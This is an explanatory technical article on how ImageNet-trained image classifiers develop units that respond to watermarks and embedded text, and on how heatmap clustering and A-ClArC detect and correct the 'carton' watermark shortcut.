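# Watermark and embedded-text detector units in ImageNet-trained networks

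## Background: ImageNet, network units and the text printed on web photographs

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled web photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Some of these classifiers also respond to writing laid over the photograph. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) show a classifier that labels a photograph of a goldfish as "goldfish". When a semi-transparent line of Chinese characters is added across the middle, the classifier changes its label to "carton", ImageNet's class for cardboard boxes. The same happens with a photograph of a pencil sharpener. When they added the characters to all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, the average probability that ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, gave to "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%.

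Many of the photographs of cartons used to train ResNet-50 contain Chinese characters, and a network that detects the characters labels more of those photographs correctly. Nobody designed ResNet-50 to read text, but researchers who examine such networks find individual units whose activations rise when text appears in an image.

### Photographs from the open web

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took the categories for ImageNet from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning. They searched for each category's synonyms on several image search engines. They also added words from the broader category ("whippet" also became "whippet dog") and translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them over 10,000 candidate pictures per category on average, but only about one image search result in ten showed the right thing. Paid workers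 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then looked at the candidates next to a definition and marked whether each picture contained the object. The researchers kept a picture if a clear majority of workers accepted it.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the search query had already fixed the label before workers voted, so their votes decided only whether a picture stayed. The instructions told them to accept pictures regardless of clutter. Deng and colleagues measured a precision of 99.7%, but that figure doesn't show what else is in the frame, because a picture of a cardboard box with a phone number across it still counts as a correct picture of a cardboard box.

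Factories print text on photographs to help buyers find the factory, photographers do it to get credit, and stock agencies stamp their previews to prevent unpaid use. Shops add their web address or logo, and cameras print the date. Here, "watermark" means any such text or logo that an owner, seller or host site lays over a photograph, not the hidden marks that some companies put into AI output. "Embedded text" also includes writing in the scene itself, such as a shop sign or the title on a book.

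Evidence on which of these marks appear in ImageNet is patchy. Li and colleagues read the Chinese characters on the carton pictures and found the names of carton factories and their contact people. The Chinese-language queries probably brought in many of these pictures. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) found a second mark on carton pictures, in Latin letters at the bottom right, which also occurs in other classes. They also found watermarks on pictures of garbage trucks and mountain bikes. ImageNet probably contains web addresses, printed dates, stock-agency marks and company logos as well, since its pictures came from all over the web, but this is a guess.

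Most work uses a subset that the organisers of an annual competition put together. As Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, set out, the version in use since 2012 has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per class. A network adjusts its weights on these. Another 50,000 images, 50 per class, form the validation set, on which researchers measure accuracy. (A test set of 100,000 exists as well, but its labels are not public.)

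The training images came from the original ImageNet. The organisers collected new validation and test images by the same procedure, up to three years later according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), and the pictures they found differed somewhat from the training images. The "canoe" class has canoes, kayaks and other boats in training but only kayaks in validation, and 34 of the 50 validation pictures of planetariums show one building in Buenos Aires. Watermarks also differ between the sets. Li and colleagues found none of the Chinese watermarks on the validation pictures of cartons. A network that relies on those watermarks therefore loses accuracy on that class in validation, but the accuracy figure alone doesn't show why.

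### From pixels to a class output

ResNet-50, for example, takes in a photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values. Its first layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here covering 7 by 7 pixels in all three colours, that slides across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. This produces a map of 112 by 112 responses, which are high wherever the picture fits the filter's pattern. A filter and its map together are called a channel.

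Later layers apply filters to the maps from earlier layers, so their channels can respond to larger and more complicated patterns, from edges to crossing strokes and eventually something like a written character. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels, each with a coarse map of 7 by 7 positions.

A unit is one scalar output inside the network. Taking either the average or the maximum of a channel's map reduces it to one number, and the choice matters for text. Suppose a watermark raises 5 of the 49 positions by 10 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average rises by about 1, while the maximum may rise by 10. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) uses the average. This can make a small mark look faint, but it matches ResNet-50, which itself passes on only the average.

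Those 2,048 averages form the feature layer, the last layer before the class outputs. It is also the layer that people usually keep when they reuse a trained network for a new task. From it the network computes one score, or logit, for each of the 1,000 classes:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{2048} w_{ck}\,u_k$$

Here $u_k$ is the activation of unit $k$ in the feature layer, $w_{ck}$ is the learned weight between that unit and class $c$, $b_c$ is a constant, and the score $s_c$ is the class output. A final step, the softmax, turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The tests for units also apply to class outputs, since each is a single number.

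### Shortcuts

Training adjusts the weights to make the correct label more probable, and it does not distinguish the box from the factory name printed across it. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the object. Many researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its examiner's body language. The best-known precedent comes from PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark. Roughly a fifth of its horse pictures carry a source tag, according to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). A classifier in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) failed to recognise the horse when the tag was absent and labelled a sports car as a horse when the tag was present.

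The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines shortcuts more formally. A correlation between the label and a feature is spurious if the feature isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and the correlation becomes a shortcut once a model relies on it. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, like the water behind waterbirds. Others come from how someone sampled the pictures, and the survey's example is a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbirds. The carton watermarks don't fit neatly into either group. Box factories may well watermark their pictures more often than goldfish owners do, so the correlation may exist in the world, but it is about photographs on the web and has no bearing on what a box looks like.

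A network can rely on the watermark even when the box is in plain view because, according to the survey, models tend towards cues that are easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant ones. A line of characters in the middle of the frame probably varies less than boxes do. The box still contributes to the score. Anders and colleagues note that cues like the watermark nearly always appear together with valid signs of the class, and so influence the model much less than a trigger that an attacker deliberately plants. If so, a watermark should shift a score slightly more often than it decides it, which makes the goldfish a rather strong result.

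### Two ways to ask what a unit responds to

To find a unit's most activating images, one runs a large set of photographs through the network and picks the few that activate the unit most strongly. If nearly all of them have Chinese characters on them but otherwise show quite different things, the text is the obvious candidate for what the unit detects.

The method can only reveal responses to things the photographs contain. The validation pictures of cartons contain no Chinese watermarks, so sorting them would not show that the unit responds to those watermarks, however strong the response. The method also cannot separate things that occur together. If the top twenty images all show a cardboard box with characters across it, they could come from a unit that detects boxes, one that detects characters or one that needs both. The top images are also a small sample from one end of the activation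 range, and the unit may respond to something else at middling activations, where most pictures lie.

The other way is to make a picture. One starts from noise and changes the pixels step by step, each time in the direction that raises the unit's activation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\,u_k(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big]$$

The term $R(x)$ penalizes images that look unnatural, such as those full of fine static, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The result, $x^*$, is the unit's synthetic preferred image. It does not depend on which photographs the researcher has, and it can separate the characters from the box, because the procedure can leave out the box if characters alone are enough to activate the unit.

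Generating an image to maximize a unit's activation also has weaknesses. If a unit responds to both characters and wire fences, the image may show only one of them, depending on where the search started. The penalty used in the search also affects the image. And because the procedure often raises the activation far above what any photograph produces, the image may exaggerate a pattern that matters little in practice.

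Both methods end with a person looking at pictures and deciding what they have in common. Anders and colleagues warn of investigator bias in this kind of work, and the risk seems real with text because dense, high-contrast strokes look like writing to someone hoping to find it.

### Counting pairs: the AUC

A numerical test compares one unit's activations on a set of clean photographs with its activations on copies that have text added. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random copy with text activates the unit more than a random clean photograph.

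Suppose three watermarked images give activations of 5, 4 and 2, and three clean images give 3, 1 and 0. That makes nine pairs of one watermarked and one clean image. The 5 beats all three clean values, and so does the 4. The 2 beats the 1 and the 0 but loses to the 3. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. (A tie counts as half.)

An AUC of 1 means that every watermarked image ranks above every clean one, and 0.5 is chance. An AUC near 0 is also informative, as Bykov and colleagues explain, because a unit that text reliably deactivates separates the two sets as well as one that text activates.

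Some features of the measure are easy to overlook:

- It uses only the order of the activations. If the 5 were 500, the AUC would still be 0.89, so a high value is compatible with a tiny effect.
- It compares each watermarked image with every clean one, including images of other things. In the example, the text might have taken the three photographs from 3 to 5, from 1 to 4 and from 0 to 2. The activation rose every time, and the AUC still falls short of 1 because the photographs differed to begin with.
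- Small samples prove little. If one deals six different numbers at random into two groups of three, the first group does at least this well one time in ten. With hundreds of images on each side, luck of this size practically disappears.

### Sensitive units, detector units and classes that depend on text

A unit is sensitive if its activation separates images with added text from the same images without it, so its AUC is far from 0.5. Calling a unit sensitive is a fairly weak claim, because added text introduces thin strokes, sharp corners and a band of changed brightness, and a unit that normally responds to railings or printed fabric might well react to any of these.

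To count as a detector, a unit must also have text as the main trigger in its most activating images or its synthetic preferred image. A unit can pass the first test and fail this one, or the reverse. For instance, a unit whose top photographs all show large shop signs may fail the first test if that test used small, faint watermarks.

Neither term implies a fault in the network. Bykov and colleagues found that the class outputs most sensitive to Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits included "web site" and "book jacket", which naturally contain writing. Up to 285 of the 1,000 class outputs in one network were especially sensitive to Chinese characters, but the classes at the top of that list do not naturally contain writing. The researchers take this as a sign of a shortcut, a judgement that depends on what the classes depict and could not be made from the AUC alone.

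A network can contain a unit that detects text even if its predictions hardly change when text appears. In the formula for the class output, the unit's effect on a class score depends on its weight to that class. Suppose a watermark raises one unit in the feature layer by 2. If the unit's weight to "carton" is 0.5, the carton score goes up by 1, which multiplies the odds of "carton" against a class with an unchanged score by about 2.7. The unit has no effect on the goldfish score if its weight to "goldfish" is zero. The same watermark may also change many of the other 2,047 units, whose contributions can add to this one or cancel it. Even a net rise of 1 in the carton score would not change the prediction if "goldfish" was ahead by 6. Whether any class depends on the unit can be tested by adding text to images, or switching off the unit, and measuring the change in the class outputs.

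## Text-responding units in the first ImageNet networks

Researchers found units that respond to text several years before anyone connected them with watermarks. Between 2013 and 2017, several groups studied what the layers of ImageNet networks compute, and their visualizations repeatedly showed text alongside dog faces, wheels and flowers. Most of the groups used AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, or a close copy of it. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, the last of which has 256 channels. These are followed by two fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, and then the 1,000 class outputs. The text units that these groups found in AlexNet-type networks are in the third, fourth and fifth layers, so their activations pass through at least two more layers before reaching a class output.

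### One of six units in R-CNN

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced R-CNN, a system that finds objects in a photograph and draws boxes around them. R-CNN picks out about 2,000 candidate regions per photograph, warps each one to a square of 227 by 227 pixels and runs it through a copy of AlexNet. To see what this network had learned, Girshick and colleagues treated a single unit as an object detector in its own right.

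They first computed the unit's activation on about 10 million regions from the test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, an edition of the benchmark with the tagged horse pictures. The network had not trained on these photographs. They then sorted the regions from highest to lowest activation, removed any region that overlapped heavily with one ranked above it, and displayed the top 16 that remained. Each photograph had 2,000 regions, many of them nearly identical, so without the removal step a single shop sign could have filled the whole display.

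A unit in this display is one position on a channel's map after pooling shrinks the map to 6 by 6. There are 9,216 units but only 256 distinct filters, because each channel applies the same filter at every position. Each unit covers up to 195 by 195 pixels of the input, so a unit near the centre covers almost the whole region.

Girshick and colleagues displayed six of the 256 units, which they chose "to show a representative sample of what the network learns". They described one as aligned with text. The others responded to people, to dog faces and arrays of dots, to red blobs, to triangular structures with windows, and to shiny reflections.

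Girshick and colleagues first trained the displayed network on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They then fine-tuned it, continuing the training on a second dataset, PASCAL VOC 2007, with a new output layer for that benchmark's 20 classes plus background. The text unit could in principle have come from the fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning seems unlikely to account for the text unit. It raised the detection score (mean average precision, out of 100) by 9.5 points when the detector used the last fully connected layer, but by only 3.1 points when it used the layer with the text unit. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, measured how selectively the filters in each layer responded to PASCAL's classes before and after fine-tuning. They found a significant change only in the two fully connected layers. Text is not a PASCAL class,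 so this measure could have missed a change in the text unit. Networks that were never fine-tuned are better evidence.

### Text in networks trained only on ImageNet

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a modified AlexNet on ImageNet alone and found a channel in its third layer that responded to text. For each channel they displayed, they took the nine strongest activations over the validation photographs. For each one, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and reversed the network's operations layer by layer to produce an image of the structure that caused the activation.

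The tracing is useful because the photographs alone can be misleading. The top patches for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the channel responded to the grass behind the objects. The same step should help show whether a text channel responds to the letters or to the sign they are printed on.

In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) found text detectors in the fourth and fifth convolutional layers of a near-copy of AlexNet, again trained only on ImageNet. Their program shows all of a layer's maps at once while the network processes webcam video. They found many detectors for text, faces and shoulders that kept responding as they moved themselves or objects in front of the camera. The program also allows quick experiments, such as turning over a book that a channel responds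 to and seeing whether the response goes away.

Their second tool makes synthetic preferred images. Instead of subtracting a penalty, it cleans up the picture after each step:

$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial u_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step towards higher activation and $r$ is the clean-up. Yosinski and colleagues used four kinds of clean-up: shrinking all pixel values a little, blurring, blanking out faint pixels, and blanking out pixels that contribute little to the activation. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four combinations that worked well together.

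They recommend using the live view and the synthetic images together, and show why with one fifth-layer channel. The nine training images that activated it most all showed dog faces, but on the webcam it also responded to flowers on a blanket. None of the nine images contained flowers, though the synthetic images partly revealed this second trigger.

### Why a network without a "text" class learns to detect text

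None of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is "text" or "face". Yosinski and colleagues argue that networks learn to detect both because they are "useful partial information" for a later decision about the class. They compare this with networks trained only to tell playgrounds from restaurant patios and living rooms, which also learned to detect chairs, books and sofas.

The formula for the class output makes the mechanism easier to see. Training lowers the loss $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y$. For a unit in the feature layer, the push that one photograph exerts on the activation is

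$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_k} = w_{yk} - \sum_{c} p_c\,w_{ck}$$

Training therefore pushes the unit's activation up if its weight to the correct label is higher than its average weight across all classes, with each class counted in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a unit responds weakly to lettering and has a weight of 0.5 to "menu" (an ImageNet class) and zero to everything else. If the network gives "menu" a probability of 0.2 on a photograph of a menu, the average weight is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the push is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. On a photograph of a goldfish with the same probability for "menu", the push is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. Over many photographs, the filters beneath the unit shift towards features that are present in menus but not in goldfish, and lettering is probably one of them. In AlexNet, the same signal passes back through the fully connected layers to the convolutional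 ones.

A factory's phone number across a photograph of a box would produce the same kind of push towards "carton".

### Text channels in GoogLeNet

By 2017 the pictures were much clearer, and researchers preferred to study GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which had won the classification task in the 2014 competition. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) synthesized images that strongly activate its channels. One way to suppress meaningless static was to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Another was to penalize fine detail, for instance by blurring, but they point out that this also discourages genuine edges. That would be a particular problem for text, which consists mostly of edges.

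The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows the channels of nine GoogLeNet layers. In layer 4a, an early-middle layer, one of the four captioned examples is labeled "Text, rivets". Rivets and printed letters are both small, high-contrast marks in rows, so the channel may respond to that pattern more than to writing itself.

Another channel in the same layer suggests some caution about captions in general. A single synthetic image for this channel appeared to show the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they all had a fur texture. A photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour also activated the channel. In a later layer, Olah and colleagues found a channel that responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies, which no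 single caption would cover.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, ran one million training photographs through the same network and recorded the activations of all of a layer's channels at one random position in each photograph. They arranged these records on a flat map so that similar ones lay close together, averaged the records within each cell of a grid, and made a synthetic image for each average. One side of the map of layer 4c is full of what they call text detectors, which they expect to help identify the classes "menu", "web site" and "book jacket". Layer 5a appears to use text and pattern detectors from layer 4b to tell menus from crossword puzzles and rulers.

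Each atlas cell averages over combinations of channels, so this is evidence that GoogLeNet represents text, but not that it has a dedicated text channel. Carter and colleagues also labelled each cell with the class it most supports, using an approximation of the cell's effect on the class outputs. They warn that these labels can be rather chaotic in layers as early as 4c.

### How many, what kind of text, and which classes

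The examples are enough to establish that text units exist. Separate groups found them in separately trained networks, using methods with different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to be a coincidence or a quirk of one way of displaying units.

These papers don't give a count of text units. Girshick and colleagues picked their six R-CNN units rather than drawing them at random, so the one text unit among them doesn't imply that about 43 of the 256 are text units. Zeiler and Fergus did choose their channels at random, which makes it a little less likely that text channels are extremely rare. Yosinski and colleagues published a synthetic image for every channel in all five convolutional layers, and the GoogLeNet gallery is similarly complete, so the images needed for a count were available. *Network Dissection* (2017) later labelled units more systematically.

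It's also unclear how reliably the units detect text. Agrawal and colleagues object that even if a filter's top ten images all show cats, its response to other cats remains unknown. They ask for high precision (most of what activates the filter is a cat) and high recall (most cats activate it). If 1,000 of 10,000 photographs contain writing, and a unit fires on 2,000 photographs, including 500 with writing, its precision is 25% and its recall is 50%. The 16 photographs that activate it most could still all contain writing.

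When Agrawal and colleagues applied this test to the fifth layer, using PASCAL's object classes, they found only a few filters that worked as detectors for a class. Usually, several filters had to respond together to tell classes apart. They also found that replacing every activation with an on or off value barely reduced performance. This suggests that the strongest activations, which are the ones these displays show, carry little more information for the task than weak ones.

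The evidence here is mostly about writing in the scene, such as text held up to a webcam, so it is unclear whether the units also respond to watermarks. The R-CNN regions could include both kinds of text, since some PASCAL pictures carry a printed source tag, but Girshick and colleagues did not sort them. A unit that detects letters on a sign may well respond to letters laid over a photograph, because both reach the network as pixels, though a faint, semi-transparent watermark might activate it less. None of these groups reported adding text to a photograph and comparing the activations before and after. They also didn't record which script the units preferred, and researchers found separate detectors for Chinese and Latin characters only in later networks.

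The best early evidence on whether a class depends on a text-responding unit comes from one photograph of a car with text on it. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded, for each position, the activation of the strongest fifth-layer channel and the probability of the correct class. The channel responded to the text, but the class probability fell most when the square covered the wheel.

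In AlexNet, a text unit's effect on a class is difficult to predict from the weights because the two fully connected layers lie between the text units and the class outputs. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) describes a version of AlexNet that avoids this problem by averaging each channel of the last convolutional layer and connecting the averages directly to the classes, as ResNet-50 does. One can then use the weights $w_{ck}$ to rank the channels for any class, or to find the classes that a text channel supports most. If a text channel had a large weight to "carton", rather than to an unsurprising class such as "menu", that would be a reason to look at the training photographs.

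## The carton class in VGG-16: watermarks found by clustering heatmaps

VGG-16, a widely reused network from 2014, has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, the last of which gives the class outputs. The final convolutional layer has 512 channels. A text channel there affects the "carton" output only through the three fully connected layers, so its effect is about as hard to read from the weights as it is in AlexNet.

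Anders and colleagues got around this by starting from the class. For each training image of a class, they worked out which pixels had contributed to that class's output, and then they looked for groups of images in which similar regions mattered. If some photographs of cartons owe their score mostly to the box and others to a line of characters, the two groups should come apart. The main attraction of this approach is that nobody has to suspect a watermark beforehand. (They first posted the study in 2019, and the journal *Information Fusion* published it in 2022.)

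### From a class output to a heatmap

To find the pixels, Anders and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which splits a class output into one share per pixel. The procedure first runs the image through the network as usual. It then works backwards from the class output, layer by layer, and divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units that fed it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

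Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the later layer, and $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to the activation of unit $j$, typically the activation of unit $i$ times the weight between the two. The sum over $j$ gives the total relevance that unit $i$ receives from the units it feeds.

Suppose unit $j$ has a relevance of 2, and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1. The first input gets three quarters of the relevance, or 1.5, and the second gets 0.5. If the contributions had been 3 and −1, the inputs would get 3 and −1. The shares add up to 2 in both cases, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixel shares add up to the class output. A heatmap shows the pixel shares as colours. For a photograph with a carton output of 12, the box might get 6, the characters 5 and everything else 1.

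Erasing the characters would not necessarily lower the output to 7, because the network is not linear and other units may respond differently once the characters are gone. The basic rule can also become unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 add up to only 0.1, so a relevance of 2 turns into shares of 60 and −58. Variants of the rule dampen such cases, and Anders and colleagues combined several of them, so a heatmap depends partly on the choice of variants.

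Even so, heatmaps can help to show whether a network uses a mark or was merely trained on pictures that carry it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* compared an older type of classifier, built on hand-designed image features, with a deep network on the PASCAL horse pictures that carry the source tag. The older classifier's heatmaps centred on the tag, while the deep network's centred on the horse and rider. The older classifier needed the tag to recognize the horse, but cutting it out barely changed the deep network's decision. Searching only the photographs would not have revealed this difference.

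### Grouping the heatmaps of one class

ImageNet has too many training images for anyone to inspect their heatmaps one by one. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort heatmaps, and Anders and colleagues extended the method.

SpRAy shrinks a class's heatmaps to a common small size, which speeds up the comparison and makes it statistically easier. It then builds a graph in which each heatmap has links to its nearest neighbours, the few other heatmaps most similar to it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a common way to set the strength of the link between heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

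$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Two identical heatmaps have a link of strength 1, and the strength falls towards zero as they differ more. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. Pairs of heatmaps that are not neighbours have a link strength of zero.

The next step turns the graph into coordinates. Let $S$ be the table of link strengths and $D$ a diagonal matrix with the total link strength of each heatmap. The procedure computes the eigenvectors of

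$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

and keeps the ones with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per heatmap, and these entries become the heatmap's coordinates, its spectral embedding. Heatmaps with strong links to one another end up close together.

An example with four heatmaps shows why. The first two come from images where the box mattered, and the last two come from images where the characters mattered. Links within each pair have strength 1, and links between the pairs have strength 0.05. The eigenvalues of $L$ are then 0, 0.18, 1.91 and 1.91. The eigenvector for 0 has the same entry for every heatmap, so it doesn't distinguish the groups. The eigenvector for 0.18 has entries 1, 1, −1 and −1, which separate the pairs exactly. The large jump from 0.18 to 1.91 indicates two groups.

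Real heatmaps give messier coordinates, so a standard clustering algorithm such as k-means then divides the points into groups. One could also apply k-means directly to the heatmaps, but Delzer and Bender suggest that using the graph first may be worthwhile because it also works for groups with elongated or curved shapes, which k-means alone handles badly.

SpRAy sorted the heatmaps for the horse pictures into four groups. In one, the older classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two both came from the source tag, one for portrait pictures and one for landscape ones. SpRAy separated these two because it compares heatmaps position by position, and the tag falls in a different place in each once the heatmaps are resized to a common size. This method most easily finds marks that always appear in the same place.

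### Ranking a thousand classes

In the original SpRAy, a person searched each class's eigenvalues for a large jump. That is manageable for PASCAL's 20 classes but tedious for ImageNet's 1,000. Anders and colleagues replaced this step with a separability score, $\tau$, and ranked the classes by it.

The score builds on Fisher's discriminant analysis, a classical method that compares the distance between clusters with the spread inside them. For two clusters along a single line, with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, Fisher's measure is

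$$\frac{(m_1 - m_2)^2}{v_1 + v_2}$$

Two clusters whose means are 4 apart score 8 if each has a variance of 1, but 2 if each has a variance of 4. A class gets a high tau if its heatmaps fall into tight, well-separated groups, which suggests the network reaches the same label in clearly different ways. Researchers can then start with the classes that have the highest tau.

Anders and colleagues used this method to find both carton marks, the Chinese characters across the centre and the small Latin letters at the bottom right. The letters read "alibaba" and probably come from the online marketplace of that name. The watermark in "garbage truck" also contributes to its class, and the one in "mountain bike" comes with a grey border. The search picks up anything that recurs in the same place, whether it is text or not. An earlier SpRAy analysis of PASCAL found that a deep network relied on the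 padding that makes a picture square to recognise "aeroplane". People who had looked through heatmaps of all 20 PASCAL classes had missed this.

The two marks in "carton" probably differ greatly in how much they help predict the label. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that 42 of 100 randomly chosen carton training images had the Chinese watermark. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be from about a third to a half of the class, or several hundred photographs.

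If one in 1,000 photographs in the other classes also had Chinese characters across it, and all classes were the same size, about 30% of the photographs with the characters would be of cartons, compared with 0.1% of all photographs. The characters would therefore be a very strong cue. The Latin mark is a weaker cue because it also occurs in other classes. If it were on 10% of the carton photographs and 1% of the rest, only about 1% of the marked photographs would be of cartons. These frequencies outside the carton class are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend much on the exact values.

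### How far to trust the ranking

Anders and colleagues checked the ranking on 103 classes: the 20 with the highest tau, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 drawn at random. Comparing the highest and lowest groups tests whether tau helps decide which classes to inspect first. The random classes cover the middle of the ranking, and only they could support an estimate of how common shortcuts are across ImageNet, since the other 40 were chosen for their extreme tau.

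Twenty classes are too few for the check to establish that a class with a low tau is free of shortcuts. Even if as many as one in seven such classes contained a shortcut, examining 20 of them and finding none would not be very surprising.

There are also systematic reasons why tau can be low when a network relies on a mark:

- If the mark is on nearly every picture in the class, the heatmaps all look alike and there is no second group to separate. The worst shortcuts could therefore get a low score.
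- If only a handful of pictures have the mark, they may be too few to form a group. Delzer and Bender, who tested SpRAy on datasets with very small minority groups, found that it struggles with severe imbalance and with complex features.
- If the mark moves around, its heatmaps have little in common. A colour cast over the whole picture has no particular location at all.

The Chinese watermark in the "carton" class is relatively easy to find because it is on a little under half the pictures, has high contrast and usually runs across the middle. Finding it is therefore a weaker test of the search, and the list of classes with known watermarks probably leans towards marks of this kind.

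As a partial remedy, Delzer and Bender describe clustering the relevance of units in a deeper layer instead of the relevance of pixels. Deeper channels often respond to a feature wherever it is in the image, and two features that overlap in the image may involve different channels. But the result is hard to inspect, because relevance in a deep layer doesn't form a readable picture.

A high tau doesn't always indicate a shortcut, because a network can legitimately recognize the same class in several ways. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* gives the example of ships, where the wheelhouse matters in some photographs and the sails or the bow in others. Those heatmaps could form neat clusters without any shortcut. The cluster worth examining also need not be the most separable one. The example Anders and colleagues give from "swimming trunks" came third among 32 clusters.

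The clustering uses only the heatmaps, so a person has to decide what the clusters mean, which can be difficult even when the clusters are clear. The wooden hurdles in the horse pictures are not part of a horse, so by a strict definition they are a shortcut. But they are also a sensible clue to what the animal beside them is, so whether to treat them like the source tag depends on what the classifier is for. Watermarks are easier to judge, since hardly anyone would argue that a factory's phone number is part of a box.

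### Pasting the mark onto other classes

So far, the evidence for a shortcut in "carton" is that many heatmaps show relevance on the characters. Anders and colleagues changed the images to test how the marks affect predictions and whether VGG-16 can unlearn them.

In its simplest form, their method, augmentative class artifact compensation (A-ClArC), pastes a mark from one class onto training images of other classes and then continues training the network. The network loses accuracy on these images if it still treats the mark as a sign of "carton", so training pushes it to rely on other features.

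They fine-tuned VGG-16 on 100 ImageNet classes for 10 epochs (passes through the training images). In separate runs, they pasted the mark onto 20% or 50% of the training images. They measured accuracy on a clean validation set and on a second set in which every image had the mark.

The effect of pasting depends on the rate. As a rough calculation, suppose the Chinese characters are on 42% of the carton pictures. If pasting puts them on 20% of the pictures in the other classes, they still about double the odds that a picture is a carton (42/20 = 2.1), so the cue is far weaker than before but still helps. At a rate of 50%, the ratio is 0.84, so the characters count slightly against "carton".

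Fine-tuning with pasted marks clearly improved accuracy on the watermarked set for the Chinese characters, but barely changed it for the small "alibaba" mark and the watermark from "garbage truck". The effect was largest for a mark from "jigsaw puzzle". The baseline's accuracy fell sharply when this mark was on every image, and A-ClArC raised it back to about 50%.

Guessing among 100 classes would give 1% accuracy, so 50% is a substantial recovery, but it is less clear how much of it comes from unlearning a shortcut. A large mark can also lower accuracy by covering the object, and a network trained on partly covered objects may get better at recognizing them. If the mark acts as a shortcut, the wrong answers should be mostly "jigsaw puzzle", while mistakes due to hidden objects should spread over many classes. Repeating the test with a mark of the same size that never appeared in training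 would also help separate the two explanations. The carton characters raise the same question, though a semi-transparent line of text hides much less of the picture.

One possible explanation for the flat results for the other two marks is that a small mark in the corner adds a little to the class output but rarely changes which class comes first, leaving the method little to repair. That would fit the "alibaba" mark, which is probably the weaker cue for cartons. Measuring the average change in the carton output would reveal such small effects.

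Pasting requires a clean copy of the mark, which isn't always available. A-ClArC can also work inside the network, on the activations $a$ of a chosen layer:

$$h(a) = a + v\,v^{\top}(z - a)$$

Here $v$ is a unit vector in activation space that corresponds to the mark, and $z$ is the average activation of images that have the mark. The formula changes only the component along $v$, setting it to the average for marked images. If that average is 7, every image gets a 7, so later layers can no longer use this direction to tell classes apart.

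The network still needs fine-tuning afterwards because its later layers at first respond to every image as if it had the watermark, so many images would get a higher carton output. Delzer and Bender explain that only the layers after the change should train. If the earlier layers also trained, the network could come to represent the watermark along a different direction, which would undo the correction. A companion method, P-ClArC, instead gives every image the average value of the unmarked images and can often do without fine-tuning. *Class Artifact Compensation*, a page by Fraunhofer HHI, the German research institute that helped develop both methods, lists two later variants, one of which allows unlearning for specific classes.

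Neither form of A-ClArC necessarily removes the network's ability to detect the characters. Training penalizes the link between the characters and the carton output, and the network can weaken that link by changing the weights in its last few layers. A channel that responds to Chinese characters could keep much the same activations but have less effect on the carton output.

### From pixels to units

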